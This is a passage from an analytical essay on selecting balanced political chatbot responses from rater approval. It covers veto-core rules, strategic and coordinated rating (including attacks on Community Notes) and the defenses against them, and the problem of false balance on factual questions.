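The $\epsilon$-PVC contains the responses that no group can block in this way. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, a group of 30% can block a response only if it prefers more than 75% of the model's output to that response, instead of more than 70%.

The small allowance is necessary because the exact version can be empty. Suppose a model has infinitely many possible responses, each half as likely as the one before, and every rater prefers the less likely ones. For any response there is another that every rater likes better, so all the raters together can block every response. With an allowance of $\epsilon$, the surviving responses always make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the model's output.

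Finding one takes a simple procedure:

1. Draw a large number of responses from the model.
2. Pick a rater at random and remove the response that this person likes least.
3. Keep picking raters at random and removing responses until one is left.

A group with 30% of the raters will make about 30% of the removals, or vetoes. The number of responses needed doesn't depend on population size. It grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can improve much on this rate. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many responses and questions to raters.

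For an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula for the formal guarantee requires about 10,800 responses, and the first rater would have to find the worst of them. A sample of 30 responses would include at least one member of the $\epsilon$-PVC with the same probability, so nearly all the extra effort goes into identifying which response is a member.

### How the model's output changes the result

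With unlimited responses, a group's power depends on what the model usually writes. If a group makes up 10% of the raters, it can block roughly the tenth of the output that it likes least. Suppose that 90% of raters are liberal, the model writes only balanced texts and one-sided liberal ones, and raters treat all texts of the same kind as equally good. These are the kinds of text that each rule would choose:

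| Rule | Half balanced, half liberal | 95% balanced, 5% liberal |
|---|---|---|
| MEA | Balanced | Balanced |
| Average approval | Liberal | Liberal |
| PVC | Liberal | Balanced |

In the first case, conservatives prefer only half the output to a liberal text, and they need 90% to block it. Liberals need just over 10% to block a balanced text, which they easily have. In the second case, conservatives prefer 95% of the output to a liberal text, so they can block it, while liberals prefer only 5% of the output to a balanced text, so they can't block that one. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so a developer could determine the winner just by changing the model's instructions.

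Chooi and colleagues see this dependence as useful. They imagine a model that writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Any group of more than 1% of the raters that prefers the other 99% of the output can block the insults. Under the Schulze method, by contrast, an insult wins if a slight majority enjoys it and raters consider the neutral summaries interchangeable.

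But this works only if the model's usual output is already acceptable to everyone. Chooi and colleagues suggest using either a model trained to be neutral or one that hasn't yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot, since models seem to be more politically moderate before that training. They also suggest choosing a random voter for each response and having the model write from that person's perspective. That option would count the majority's size twice. If 90% of voters were liberal, about 90% of the responses would argue their side, and conservatives could block only the worst of them.

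### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules using descriptions of 100 imaginary Americans. GPT-5-mini wrote a statement on a political topic for each person, then ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each rule chose a statement based only on how 20 of these voters ranked 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated each winner's critical $\epsilon$, the smallest allowance at which no group among all 100 voters could block it (zero is the best possible score).

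| Method | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

The veto method always picks a statement from the proportional veto core (PVC) of the 20 voters and 20 statements it sees, and its choices met the same standard almost perfectly among all 100. On all six topics, picking the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking one at random. This makes sense because a statement can be a few people's favourite and still be unacceptable to many others.

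Schulze's results are better than the theory suggests. Its average of 0.0108 on abortion means a very small allowance was usually enough to keep anyone from blocking its choice. On the other five topics, even a random statement averaged about 0.01, so the PVC excluded very little. The simulated voters' opinions may have been more varied than those of two opposed camps, which would make it harder for a majority to impose a one-sided statement.

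The researchers also had a GPT model write its own common-ground statements. With the usual mix of voters, these did well on abortion, averaging 0.0103 when the model received only the topic and 0.0030 when it also received the 20 statements and the voters' rankings of them. When all the voters were conservative, the topic-only average rose to 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced the average to 0.11, still far above the veto method's 0.001. The model's common-ground statements apparently suited a mixed population much better than a conservative one.

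The same model that wrote the original statements also simulated all of these voters, so the experiment can't show how real people would rank the statements. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't let a language model judge what counts as common ground without asking the people concerned.

The PVC often leaves several responses to choose from. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest Borda count. If raters have also given scores, average approval may be better because, unlike the vetoes, it reflects how strongly people feel.

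## Strategic rating

Scores can show how strongly raters feel, but they also let raters cheat. A rater who quite likes the balanced response can score it 0 to help a response they like more. Raters can also lie about which side they are on, and one person can coordinate ratings from several accounts. These are all forms of strategic rating, but a defense against one may not stop another.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

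The best-known result on dishonest voting is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings. As Endriss presents it in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (2024), if there are at least three candidates and any of them could win, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by lying is a dictatorship, where the same voter's favourite always wins.

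Using ratings instead of rankings doesn't prevent strategic responses. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* describes a broader result from 1973, which covers any collective decision process that doesn't involve chance. Unless one person can impose the outcome or only two outcomes are possible, a person's best response will sometimes depend on what others do, which they will have to guess.

The theorem guarantees only that some rater could gain by lying in at least one situation, which may be rare or hard for the rater to recognise. It doesn't establish how often lying would help or how much harm it would do.

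There are ways around the theorem, but on a divisive issue they tend to choose one-sided texts:

- With two candidates, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but the larger side gets its way. Averaging scores is less safe even then. Each rater does best by giving their favourite 1 and the other 0, which turns the average into a majority vote.
- A developer could draw one rater at random and use that person's favourite. In PARETO, though, the conservative text scored highest with conservatives on 17 of the 20 issues, and the liberal text scored highest with liberals on 14.
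- If the responses lie on a line from left to right and everyone prefers those closest to their own ideal, choosing the median rater's ideal is safe. But with 51 liberals and 49 conservatives who all want their own side's text, the median rater is a liberal.

### Exaggeration with three candidates

Suppose the only candidates are the balanced response and the two one-sided ones, each with its average PARETO scores. The conservative score comes first in each pair.

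| What raters report | Conservative text | Balanced text | Liberal text | Maximin picks | MEA picks | Average approval, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 0.74, 0.48 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.47, 0.75 | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Conservatives mark down the balanced text | 0.74, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.69 | 0.47, 0.75 | Conservative | Conservative | One-sided texts tie |
| Both sides mark it down | 0.74, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.75 | Conservative | Conservative | One-sided texts tie |
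| Each side gives its own text 1 and the rest 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | All three tie | One-sided texts tie | One-sided texts tie |

When conservatives report 0.40 for the balanced text, maximin picks the conservative text because its lowest group score is 0.48, against 0.47 for the liberal text. MEA also picks the conservative text. The liberal text now scores higher than the balanced one with both groups, so the balanced text leaves the frontier, and the conservative text has a smaller gap than the liberal one, 0.26 against 0.28. Average approval with equal group weights ties the one-sided texts at 0.61, and conservatives could break the tie by also scoring their own text a little higher.

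Marking down the balanced text is risky for conservatives. They gain 0.06 if their own text replaces it but lose 0.21 if the liberal text does, so the tactic benefits them on average only if the chance of getting the conservative text is above 78%. Under maximin, liberals could reverse the result just by lowering their score for the conservative text from 0.48 to 0.46.

If both sides exaggerate as much as possible, the balanced text loses its advantage under every rule in the table. When the average counts every rater equally, the larger side's text wins. Even if a coin toss decided between the one-sided texts, both sides would be worse off on average than if everyone had been honest. But if only one side went back to honest scores, it would do even worse, because all three rules would then pick the other side's text.

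### How many raters it takes

The raters on one side are unlikely to all exaggerate together. The next table shows roughly how many conservatives would have to misreport for the conservative text to win, assuming that those who misreport are otherwise typical of their side and use a tactic that suits the rule.

| Rule | Conservatives who misreport their scores, as a share of their side | Conservatives posing as liberals, as a share of the liberal group |
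|---|---|---|
| Average approval, equal groups | 16% | 12% |
| MEA | 18% | 17% |
| Maximin | 29% | 17% |

Average approval is the easiest to manipulate because raters can raise their favourite and lower its rival at the same time. Under maximin, conservative raters gain nothing by raising the conservative text's score, since liberals determine its lowest score. Under MEA, raising it backfires by widening the gap between the two groups' scores. Conservatives can instead mark every text down, which makes the conservative text look less partisan. This would be hard to detect because an honest but harsh rater would also give low scores to every text.

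Conservative raters can help the conservative text by claiming to be liberal, because their approval then seems to come from the other side. With 100 real liberals, 21 such impostors would be enough to change maximin's choice. Lying about one's side has no effect on an average that counts every rater equally, regardless of group.

Maximin and MEA magnify the influence of a small side, and therefore of the dishonest raters on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are conservative. Thirty of them could make maximin choose the conservative text, and 18 could do the same under MEA. If every rater counts equally, even all 100 couldn't do it, because their text would average only 0.53 and the liberal one 0.675. However, 42 of them could make the balanced text beat the liberal one by rating the balanced text 1 and the liberal text 0, so strategic rating doesn't always favour one-sided texts.

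Under the proportional veto core (PVC), those 100 conservatives couldn't block any of the three texts if all three were equally likely. With a panel that is 51% liberal, each side could block one, and lying could backfire. Honest raters would block the other side's text, leaving the balanced one. If conservatives falsely ranked the balanced text last, they would block it instead of the liberal text, which would then be the only one left.

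These thresholds are lower on bitterly disputed issues. If conservatives' honest score for the balanced text were 0.55, as it may have been on abortion, 13% of them could change maximin's choice. Small changes also take fewer strategic raters than large ones. If one candidate tilted slightly towards conservatives, scoring 0.71 with them and 0.64 with liberals, about 6% of conservatives could get it chosen over the balanced text by giving the balanced text 0. Liberals' score for the chosen text would then be only 0.05 lower.

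### What honesty costs in training

Kleine Buening and colleagues study people who lie to influence how a chatbot is trained. Each rater compares pairs of responses and may answer as if they had different preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by doing this, whatever the others report:

$$U_i(D_i, D_{-i}) \ge U_i(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})$$

Here $U_i$ is the benefit rater $i$ expects from the trained chatbot, $D_i$ is that rater's honest set of comparisons, $\tilde{D}_i$ is any dishonest set, and $D_{-i}$ is what everyone else reports.

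MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average benefit both fail this test. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example against the second method in which one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature of responses that matters to nobody. This gives that rater enough influence to ruin the result for everyone else.

With $k$ raters, a strategyproof method, which rules out all such lies, can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit, however much data it has. For 100 raters, that is 1%. The proof treats training as an election, where a strategyproof method must always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. That rater might want what the other 99 dislike, or both options might be almost worthless to everyone. The $1/k$ limit describes the worst case, and the PARETO averages are far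 from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own algorithm allows a small incentive to lie in return for much better results. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of preferences that best explains a rater's choices. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature of a response.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
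3. For each feature, find every median weight that is possible within those margins.
4. Choose the chatbot behaviour whose average benefit is highest when calculated with the least favourable of these medians.

Someone whose weight on a feature is already above the median can't move the median by exaggerating it. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most that anyone can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours, the algorithm falls short of the best average benefit by at most

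$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The algorithm's assumptions also fit political responses badly. It must be able to adjust every feature independently, but in a 150-word text, more space for one side means less for the other. Its guarantee relies on the median being close to the average. If 51 raters want a feature and 49 want equally strongly to avoid it, the average weight is close to zero, but the median is the majority's weight, so the algorithm would discourage exaggeration by giving the larger side what it wants.

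### Coordinated accounts on Community Notes

Much of the research on coordinated rating concerns Community Notes, whose contributors can choose which notes to rate. An early version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues report that researchers had found this rule vulnerable to coordinated abuse. A bridging algorithm is harder to manipulate because approval has to come from people who usually disagree.

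Truong and colleagues tested the newer algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about as many ratings per note as on X, it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished under nearly all conditions, even though every rater was honest. That share rose above 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

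They next added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every published note was unhelpful, even though these raters weren't coordinating with one another. The algorithm has a filter for raters who often disagree with its results, and it caught most of these raters while they were rare. At around 12%, their ratings changed the results, so the filter no longer caught them.

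Raters who targeted only notes with a particular slant had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note with that slant, but notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate based on the notes' slant, attackers making up as few as 5% of all raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. An operator might notice this kind of attack, because the share of targeted notes that got published fell from around 20% to 1%. These figures come from simulations that represent each rater's bias as a single number, so the exact percentages may not apply to real people.

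Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which accounts work together to get a poor note published. Because the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, one person can control several accounts and give them rating histories that make them look like opponents. When those accounts later support the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement across a divide. In simulations on real data from X, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings each. No note with a score low enough to count as unhelpful could be moved that easily. As the section on bridging explained, a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, so checking who praised a note wouldn't reveal every attack.

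X has several safeguards that the simulations didn't include. It looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each end of the viewpoint scale. The last requirement does little against accounts that have already faked opposing viewpoints. Because of this research, X also began comparing each note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X had asked to rate it. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of accounts could vote on a given note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts.

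The 10.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many notes people could manipulate on X today. The simulations also assumed that nobody else would rate a note after the attack, but published notes attract attention and can lose their status. However, a more efficient attack might need fewer ratings than the researchers estimated. Four of the researchers worked on Community Notes for X's parent company, which helped them get the new safeguard adopted but means the study isn't an independent audit.

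### Whether partisans rate dishonestly

Showing that people could manipulate a rule is easier than finding out whether they would. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand looked for such manipulation in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (2020) by asking people how much they trusted various news sources. Participants who were told that their responses would influence what social media showed gave more politically polarised ratings, but these ratings still agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. A review, *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), reports that the study had 984 participants and that the small partisan effects on the two sides cancelled out.

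In the PARETO example, extra hostility towards the other side's texts would increase the balanced response's lead, because it would lower the one-sided texts' scores with their opponents. The danger comes from people who mark down a text they find acceptable, and Epstein and colleagues' experiment wasn't designed to test for that.

Strong political motives may even be useful. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) showed 2,380 Americans 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that were false or misleading and explain why. The researchers measured political motivation by combining hostility towards the other party, extremity of opinion and political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags and the other half 5,305. The more motivated half more often flagged headlines that favoured the other party, but 77% of their flags were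 on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the other half.

Data from the first five months of Community Notes showed a similar pattern. Three quarters of the people accepted into the programme never wrote a note. Participants with more extreme politics flagged more posts than the others (2,549 to 1,610), and both groups were right about 79% of the time in a sample that fact-checkers reviewed. The 2025 version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users gave high-quality ratings and didn't make the system's overall results worse.

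Stray and colleagues cite this work to support their hope that opposed raters will penalise both weak arguments for their own side and misleading ones for the other. That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A partisan looking for the other side's mistakes can still be right about a headline, because headlines are true or false. But a text about abortion has no correct approval score, so we can't check whether a hostile rater has found a real flaw. Martel and colleagues also warn that coordinated groups could deliberately flag accurate posts, and that the most extreme partisans might not care what is true.

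### How much applies to a paid panel

A panel like PARETO's is much harder to attack than Community Notes. Participants state their position instead of having it inferred from past ratings, so there is no history to fake. They also can't choose what they rate, and each had a 1 in 400 chance of reading any particular response. With about nine readers per side, a group would need roughly three members to read the same balanced response to change maximin's choice on a single prompt. That would take about 1,200 people, or 16% of survey participants.

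The breakdown at 12% also seems unlikely to occur when scores are averaged within each side, because it happened when saboteurs disabled a filter that averaging doesn't need. If 12% of conservatives gave the balanced text 0, its conservative score would drop from 0.68 to 0.60, and it would still beat both one-sided texts under maximin.

But random assignment doesn't prevent ordinary exaggeration. A text with one paragraph for each side is easy to recognise, so conservatives who wanted to mark down every balanced response could do so without coordinating or knowing which ones the others had read. They could also lie about their position, since the survey could not verify it. PARETO's participants had little reason to do either, because their ratings went into a research dataset. They would have more reason if they knew their scores would shape the political responses of a chatbot with millions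 of users.

### Comparing defenses

Random assignment is the best defense against coordinated accounts. It should also improve the mix of raters. David Rand told Lab Manager that if people can rate whatever they want, the only ones who do it may be those who "want to game the system", although Rand was more worried that nobody would bother. Paying raters encourages participation. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports that even small groups of laypeople, if politically balanced, agreed closely with fact-checkers when judging 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for checking.

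A developer could make it harder for raters to lie about which side they are on by asking for their positions on many issues months before showing them any responses. An impostor would then have to plan ahead without knowing which issues would matter. This works less well against someone who joins the panel intending to pose as a liberal on every issue.

Replacing each side's average with its median protects against a few extreme raters, but less well against many. If 65% of conservatives give the balanced text 0.75 or more, the median stays at 0.75 or higher until about 23% of conservatives switch to 0, then drops to 0.5. The rule would also often be unable to choose between two texts, because on a five-point scale texts with averages of 0.68 and 0.64 could easily have the same median.

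A cap reduces the effect of extreme scores without discarding as much information. If every score below 0.25 counted as 0.25, the share of conservatives needed to change maximin's choice in the three-text example would rise from 29% to about 47%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the cap would also raise zeros that raters gave honestly, which are probably most common when people read the other side's text. Asking raters only whether they approve of a text is a stricter cap. It stops them from exaggerating mild disapproval, but someone who approves of the balanced text can still claim not to.

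Some researchers have designed payments that make honesty the best choice for people who train a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such schemes are often impractical. An easier check would use PARETO's other statements. Someone who strongly denies that a response includes their view, when a whole paragraph argues for it, may be rating dishonestly. But they may sincerely think the paragraph argued it badly, so it would be safer to use this check to estimate how common dishonest rating is than to remove individual raters.

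Keeping the rule secret would make exaggeration harder to plan, because the best tactic depends on whether the rule is maximin, MEA or average approval. But a neutral response is meant to earn trust on both sides, and people have little reason to trust a rule they can't inspect. X publishes its algorithm and, after two days, its ratings. This openness helps attackers, but it allowed outside researchers to find the weaknesses described above. A developer could publish the rule in advance and the ratings afterwards, and keep only the competing responses secret during rating. PARETO came close to this by showing each person just one response per issue, without naming the model that wrote it. Raters who haven't seen the alternatives can still exaggerate, but they have to guess which response this will help.

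## False balance

Even honest raters can favor a bad response, because people can sincerely approve of a text that gets the facts wrong. One such error is false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal.

"Are humans warming the planet?" is a factual question, and about 97% of scientific reports support the answer "yes," as Koehler (2016) notes in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* A response that gave "yes" and "no" equal paragraphs would misrepresent that evidence. "Should there be a carbon tax?" depends partly on how much people should pay now to protect others later. Evidence can't settle that, so equal paragraphs can be fair.

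Many real prompts mix the two kinds of question. Someone deciding whether to support a carbon tax will also want to know whether it works. In a poll of American economists that Koehler used, 93% agreed that taxing the carbon in fuels would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The same panel split almost evenly on whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. A balanced text can therefore give equal space to both claims about the minimum wage's effect on jobs, but doing the same for claims about the carbon tax's cost would be false balance.

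People can also quickly take political sides on a medical question. The 2026 review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises news coverage that treated a September 2025 presidential warning about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

Stray and colleagues think facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly. People's values affect which sources they believe, and learning what a policy does can change what they want. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are really about sources and interpretation.

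### Why ratings alone can't rule it out

Suppose residents in each of two towns disagree about whether their tap water contains a dangerous amount of lead. Laboratory tests show that it does in the first town and doesn't in the second, but the residents haven't seen the results. In both towns, half the residents trust the water company and half don't. They rate the same three responses, one saying the water is dangerous, one saying it is safe, and one giving each view a paragraph. The two towns' ratings are identical.

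Call the full sets of ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $R$ be any selection rule that uses nothing else. Since $r_1 = r_2$,

$$R(r_1) = R(r_2)$$

and both towns get the same response. If it says that the water is dangerous, it is wrong in the second town. If it says that the water is safe, it is wrong in the first. If it gives each view a paragraph, it is falsely balanced in both. No rule that uses only ratings can therefore guarantee against false balance.

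Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If the rule picks the "dangerous" response with probability $q$, the first town gets an accurate response with probability $q$ and the second with probability at most $1-q$. At least one town therefore has no better than an even chance of getting an accurate response.

The argument applies however the rule groups raters or uses their past ratings. It even applies to a panel of experts, who could also give identical ratings in two situations where the facts differ. That should happen less often with experts, because their ratings depend more on the evidence. The proof shows that ratings can't guarantee factual accuracy, but they can still be a useful guide if the raters know something about the facts.

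### How each rule goes wrong

To compare the rules, suppose a claim is true, and the people who accept it and those who reject it rate texts as the two sides did in PARETO. Each side gives about 0.75 to a text that argues its own view, 0.48 to one that argues the opposite view, and 0.68 to a balanced text.

Maximum equal approval (MEA) and maximin pick the balanced text whether 5% or 95% of people reject the claim. A small mistaken group gets as much space as everyone else, provided whoever runs the process counts it as a side.

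Average approval picks the text that states the claim outright only if more than about 74% of raters accept it. Between 26% and 74% it picks the balanced text, and below 26% it picks the text that denies the claim. If the claim is true, this works well when nearly everyone believes it and very badly when most people haven't accepted it yet.

Proportional rules also depend on how many people believe something. If a developer chooses five statements, justified representation entitles a group of 20% who approve of the same false statement to be represented. If space is proportional to support, a false view with 30% support gets 45 words of a 150-word response. Under the proportional veto core, the same 30% could block plain statements of the facts if those were among the texts they liked least and made up a small enough share of the model's output.

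Bridging algorithms can withhold a true statement because one side rejects it. Suppose an accurate note scores 0.9 with one side and 0.2 with the other, and the sides are at −0.4 and 0.4 on the viewpoint scale. The limit on the note factor allows a gap of only about 0.40 between their scores, so the note fails. Truong and colleagues cite a study of X in which users never saw the accurate notes written for 74% of misleading posts. Partisan rejection can't explain all of these cases, since many notes get too few ratings.

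### The case that approval favours the facts

Stray and colleagues expect MEA to push responses towards accuracy anyway, because they hope each side will penalise misleading arguments from the other. A falsehood that helps one side should then lower the response's approval on the other, so MEA should be less likely to select that response.

This could work, as the first two rows of this invented example show:

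| Version of a balanced text | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a false claim that helps side 2 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Leaves out both claims | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Adds a true claim that helps side 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

MEA picks the version without the false claim because side 1 noticed the falsehood and marked down the version containing it. But if side 2 wrongly believes the true claim in the last row is false, it marks that version down just as much, and MEA leaves out the true claim too. Raters penalise what they think is misleading, so the process favours accuracy only if they recognise true claims more reliably than they reject unwelcome ones.

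Martel and colleagues found that politically motivated people mostly flag headlines that really are false, which gives some support to this hope. Stray and colleagues leave the question for future work, and PARETO can't be used to answer it because its issues all depend on values.

Among participants who disliked a balanced response, 10% complained in their comments of false balance or "both-sidesism", compared with 6% for default responses. The 10% is only about 15 comments, so the difference could be chance. Because people disliked balanced responses less often, the complaint came up in about 0.4% of all readings for both kinds of response. The category includes factual objections and moral ones, such as the complaint that a text gave too little weight to a serious harm.

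A low rate of complaints wouldn't show that the texts were accurate, since raters can't complain about an imbalance they don't notice. The balanced texts may also have contained few factual claims that could be wrong. Among people who liked a balanced text, only 3% praised its evidence and 13% praised its accuracy, compared with 10% and 24% among people who liked a default text.

### What readers conclude from two sides

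Koehler tested whether opposing comments change what people think experts believe, even when people see the exact percentages. In one study, 393 Americans each read an economic statement and saw the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Koehler told these participants that the comments came from opposite sides, so they had good reason not to treat the pair as typical.

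The comments still made people think the economists agreed less. The effect was large for the two statements with a strong consensus, including the one on carbon taxes, and small for the two that divided the panel. People who read comments on the consensus statements were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Koehler found a similar but modest effect with film reviews. In one version, people who saw only a table of critics' verdicts estimated the average score of well-reviewed films at 89 out of 100, while those who also read one good and one bad review estimated 84.

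PARETO's balanced texts are structured much like these pairs of comments, but they don't include a count of experts. If a developer used the same template for a factual question, readers would probably understand the evidence less accurately than Koehler's participants did.

*The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that a lay reader can rationally conclude from a balanced report that the evidence is divided, because the report may be the only evidence they have about a specialised dispute. On this view, if that conclusion is wrong, whoever chose the balanced format is to blame for the error.

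One remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most experts or most of the evidence stand. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian arguments lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. When participants then read a statement about the broader consensus, the reduction disappeared, and some beliefs ended up closer to the evidence than before.

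This seems to conflict with Koehler's result that exact percentages didn't prevent the distortion. But everyone in Koehler's studies saw the numbers, so those studies can't show how much worse the distortion would have been without them. Explaining in words what the numbers mean may also help readers.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports experiments in which 887 people, mostly German students, watched a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The debate reduced their willingness to get vaccinated, and having five defenders of the vaccine face one opponent, instead of three against three, made no reliable difference to that effect. In the third experiment all the defenders spoke, but they divided the same arguments among themselves, so the result doesn't show whether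 giving the stronger case more space would help.

The debate did less damage when a defender directly rebutted the opponent's claims. A short text beforehand explaining false balance also helped, but only slightly. Such a warning may not work in every case. Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, gave 307 people a report in which nearly 90% of experts agreed that body language is an unreliable sign of lying. Three comments from each side lowered the perceived consensus, and a warning barely helped. Most people already believe they can spot a liar, so they may have welcomed a reason to doubt the experts.

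For a chatbot, a plain sentence saying which side the evidence supports and a direct reply to the weaker argument look more promising than a general warning. But nobody in these experiments was talking to a chatbot, and chatbot users, unlike newspaper readers, can ask follow-up questions.

### When leaving a view out misleads

A response can also mislead by leaving out a view that many people hold. If a user asks what Americans think about vaccine safety, a response that mentions only the scientific consensus misrepresents public opinion. If the evidence is mixed, as it was on the minimum wage, which divided the economists, presenting one answer as settled is as inaccurate as false balance.

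Omission can also reduce trust, since approval and trust went together in PARETO. About a quarter of participants who disliked a response complained that it ignored the user's perspective or context. Someone who believes a false claim and gets a response that never mentions it would miss the rebuttal, and may also conclude that the chatbot is hiding something and look for a source that agrees with them.

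Schmid and colleagues think false balance is a problem because of the weight it gives an unscientific view, and that merely including the view does no harm. But in their own data, hearing the opponent lowered support for the vaccine even when a defender replied. Repeating a false claim to people who have never heard it therefore does some harm. This suggests a rough test based on what users are likely to know already. The response should name a popular mistaken view, describe it fairly and say why the evidence is against it, but it can leave out a mistaken view that hardly anyone has heard of unless the user asks.

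People who hold the mistaken view will probably score a response like this lower than an evenly balanced one. Someone could measure the difference by repeating the PARETO survey on factual issues, with and without a sentence about the weight of evidence.

### How accurate are mixed crowds?

Ratings can help with facts only if raters are good at judging accuracy. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate news articles from just the headline and opening lines, and compared their ratings with those of three professional fact-checkers who had researched each article. When participants also saw the publisher's name, the average rating from eight laypeople, with equal numbers from each political side, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62, which is not significantly different. A group of 26 laypeople rated a true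 article higher than one that was not true 86% of the time.

The fact-checkers' disagreements limit what this comparison can show. All three put an article in the same category only 49% of the time, and their ratings correlated less on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69). The crowd did better on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous.

Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* (2021). In their study, 90 Americans and six fact-checkers judged each of 135 articles from suspect news sources within 24 hours. Groups of up to 25 laypeople fell well short of the fact-checkers, however the researchers combined their judgments. Machine learning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Fresh stories may be harder to judge because raters are less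 likely to have seen a correction.

PARETO had about 19 readers per response, within the range that worked for Allen and colleagues. But raters in both crowd studies judged whether something was true, while PARETO's readers responded to the statement "I approve of this AI response." Judging whether a 150-word text gives each claim the right weight is also harder than spotting a false headline, because a falsely balanced text can consist entirely of true sentences.

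### Adding information to the ratings

**Using the rule only for questions of value.** In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall wants models to set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and to say so when the evidence is overwhelming. The developer would have to sort questions into these two kinds. Hall calls deciding what counts as "settled" enormously difficult, and suggests that developers aim first to be open about how they do it. Labelling whole prompts would fail for a topic like a carbon tax, which raises questions of both fact and value. Separating the claims within a response would work better, with evidence determining what it says about costs and raters' approval determining how it presents the values. But people who lose the argument about costs would then have a reason to insist that the question was about values.

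A developer could remove misleading candidates before applying MEA to the rest. Suppose a falsely balanced text gets 0.68 from people who reject a true claim and 0.69 from people who accept it. A second text, which describes both views and explains which one the evidence supports, gets 0.58 and 0.74. A third, which simply argues for the claim, gets 0.47 and 0.75. MEA picks the falsely balanced text from these three, but if a checker removes that text first, MEA picks the second. The two towns could also get different responses, because the checker would know the laboratory results.

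A fact-checker who can remove texts decides the outcome. According to a Poynter study that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans think fact-checkers are biased. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes that sometimes only one organisation checks a claim, and recommends comparing several. A developer could have checkers chosen by both sides review each text and remove it only if they all agree, but then a single checker could block the removal of a false claim. Checking sentences individually would also miss a text that is misleading only as a whole.

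Raters could say whether a response is accurate as well as whether they approve of it, and the rule could drop any response with a low accuracy score. This leaves the decision with the public. However, the accuracy ratings add less information than they appear to, because people tend to rate a news story's accuracy and fairness alike. The argument about the two towns also still applies, and people can now disagree about whose accuracy ratings should count. If a response needs a good score from both sides, either side can block an accurate response it dislikes. If the developer pools the ratings, the larger side has more influence.

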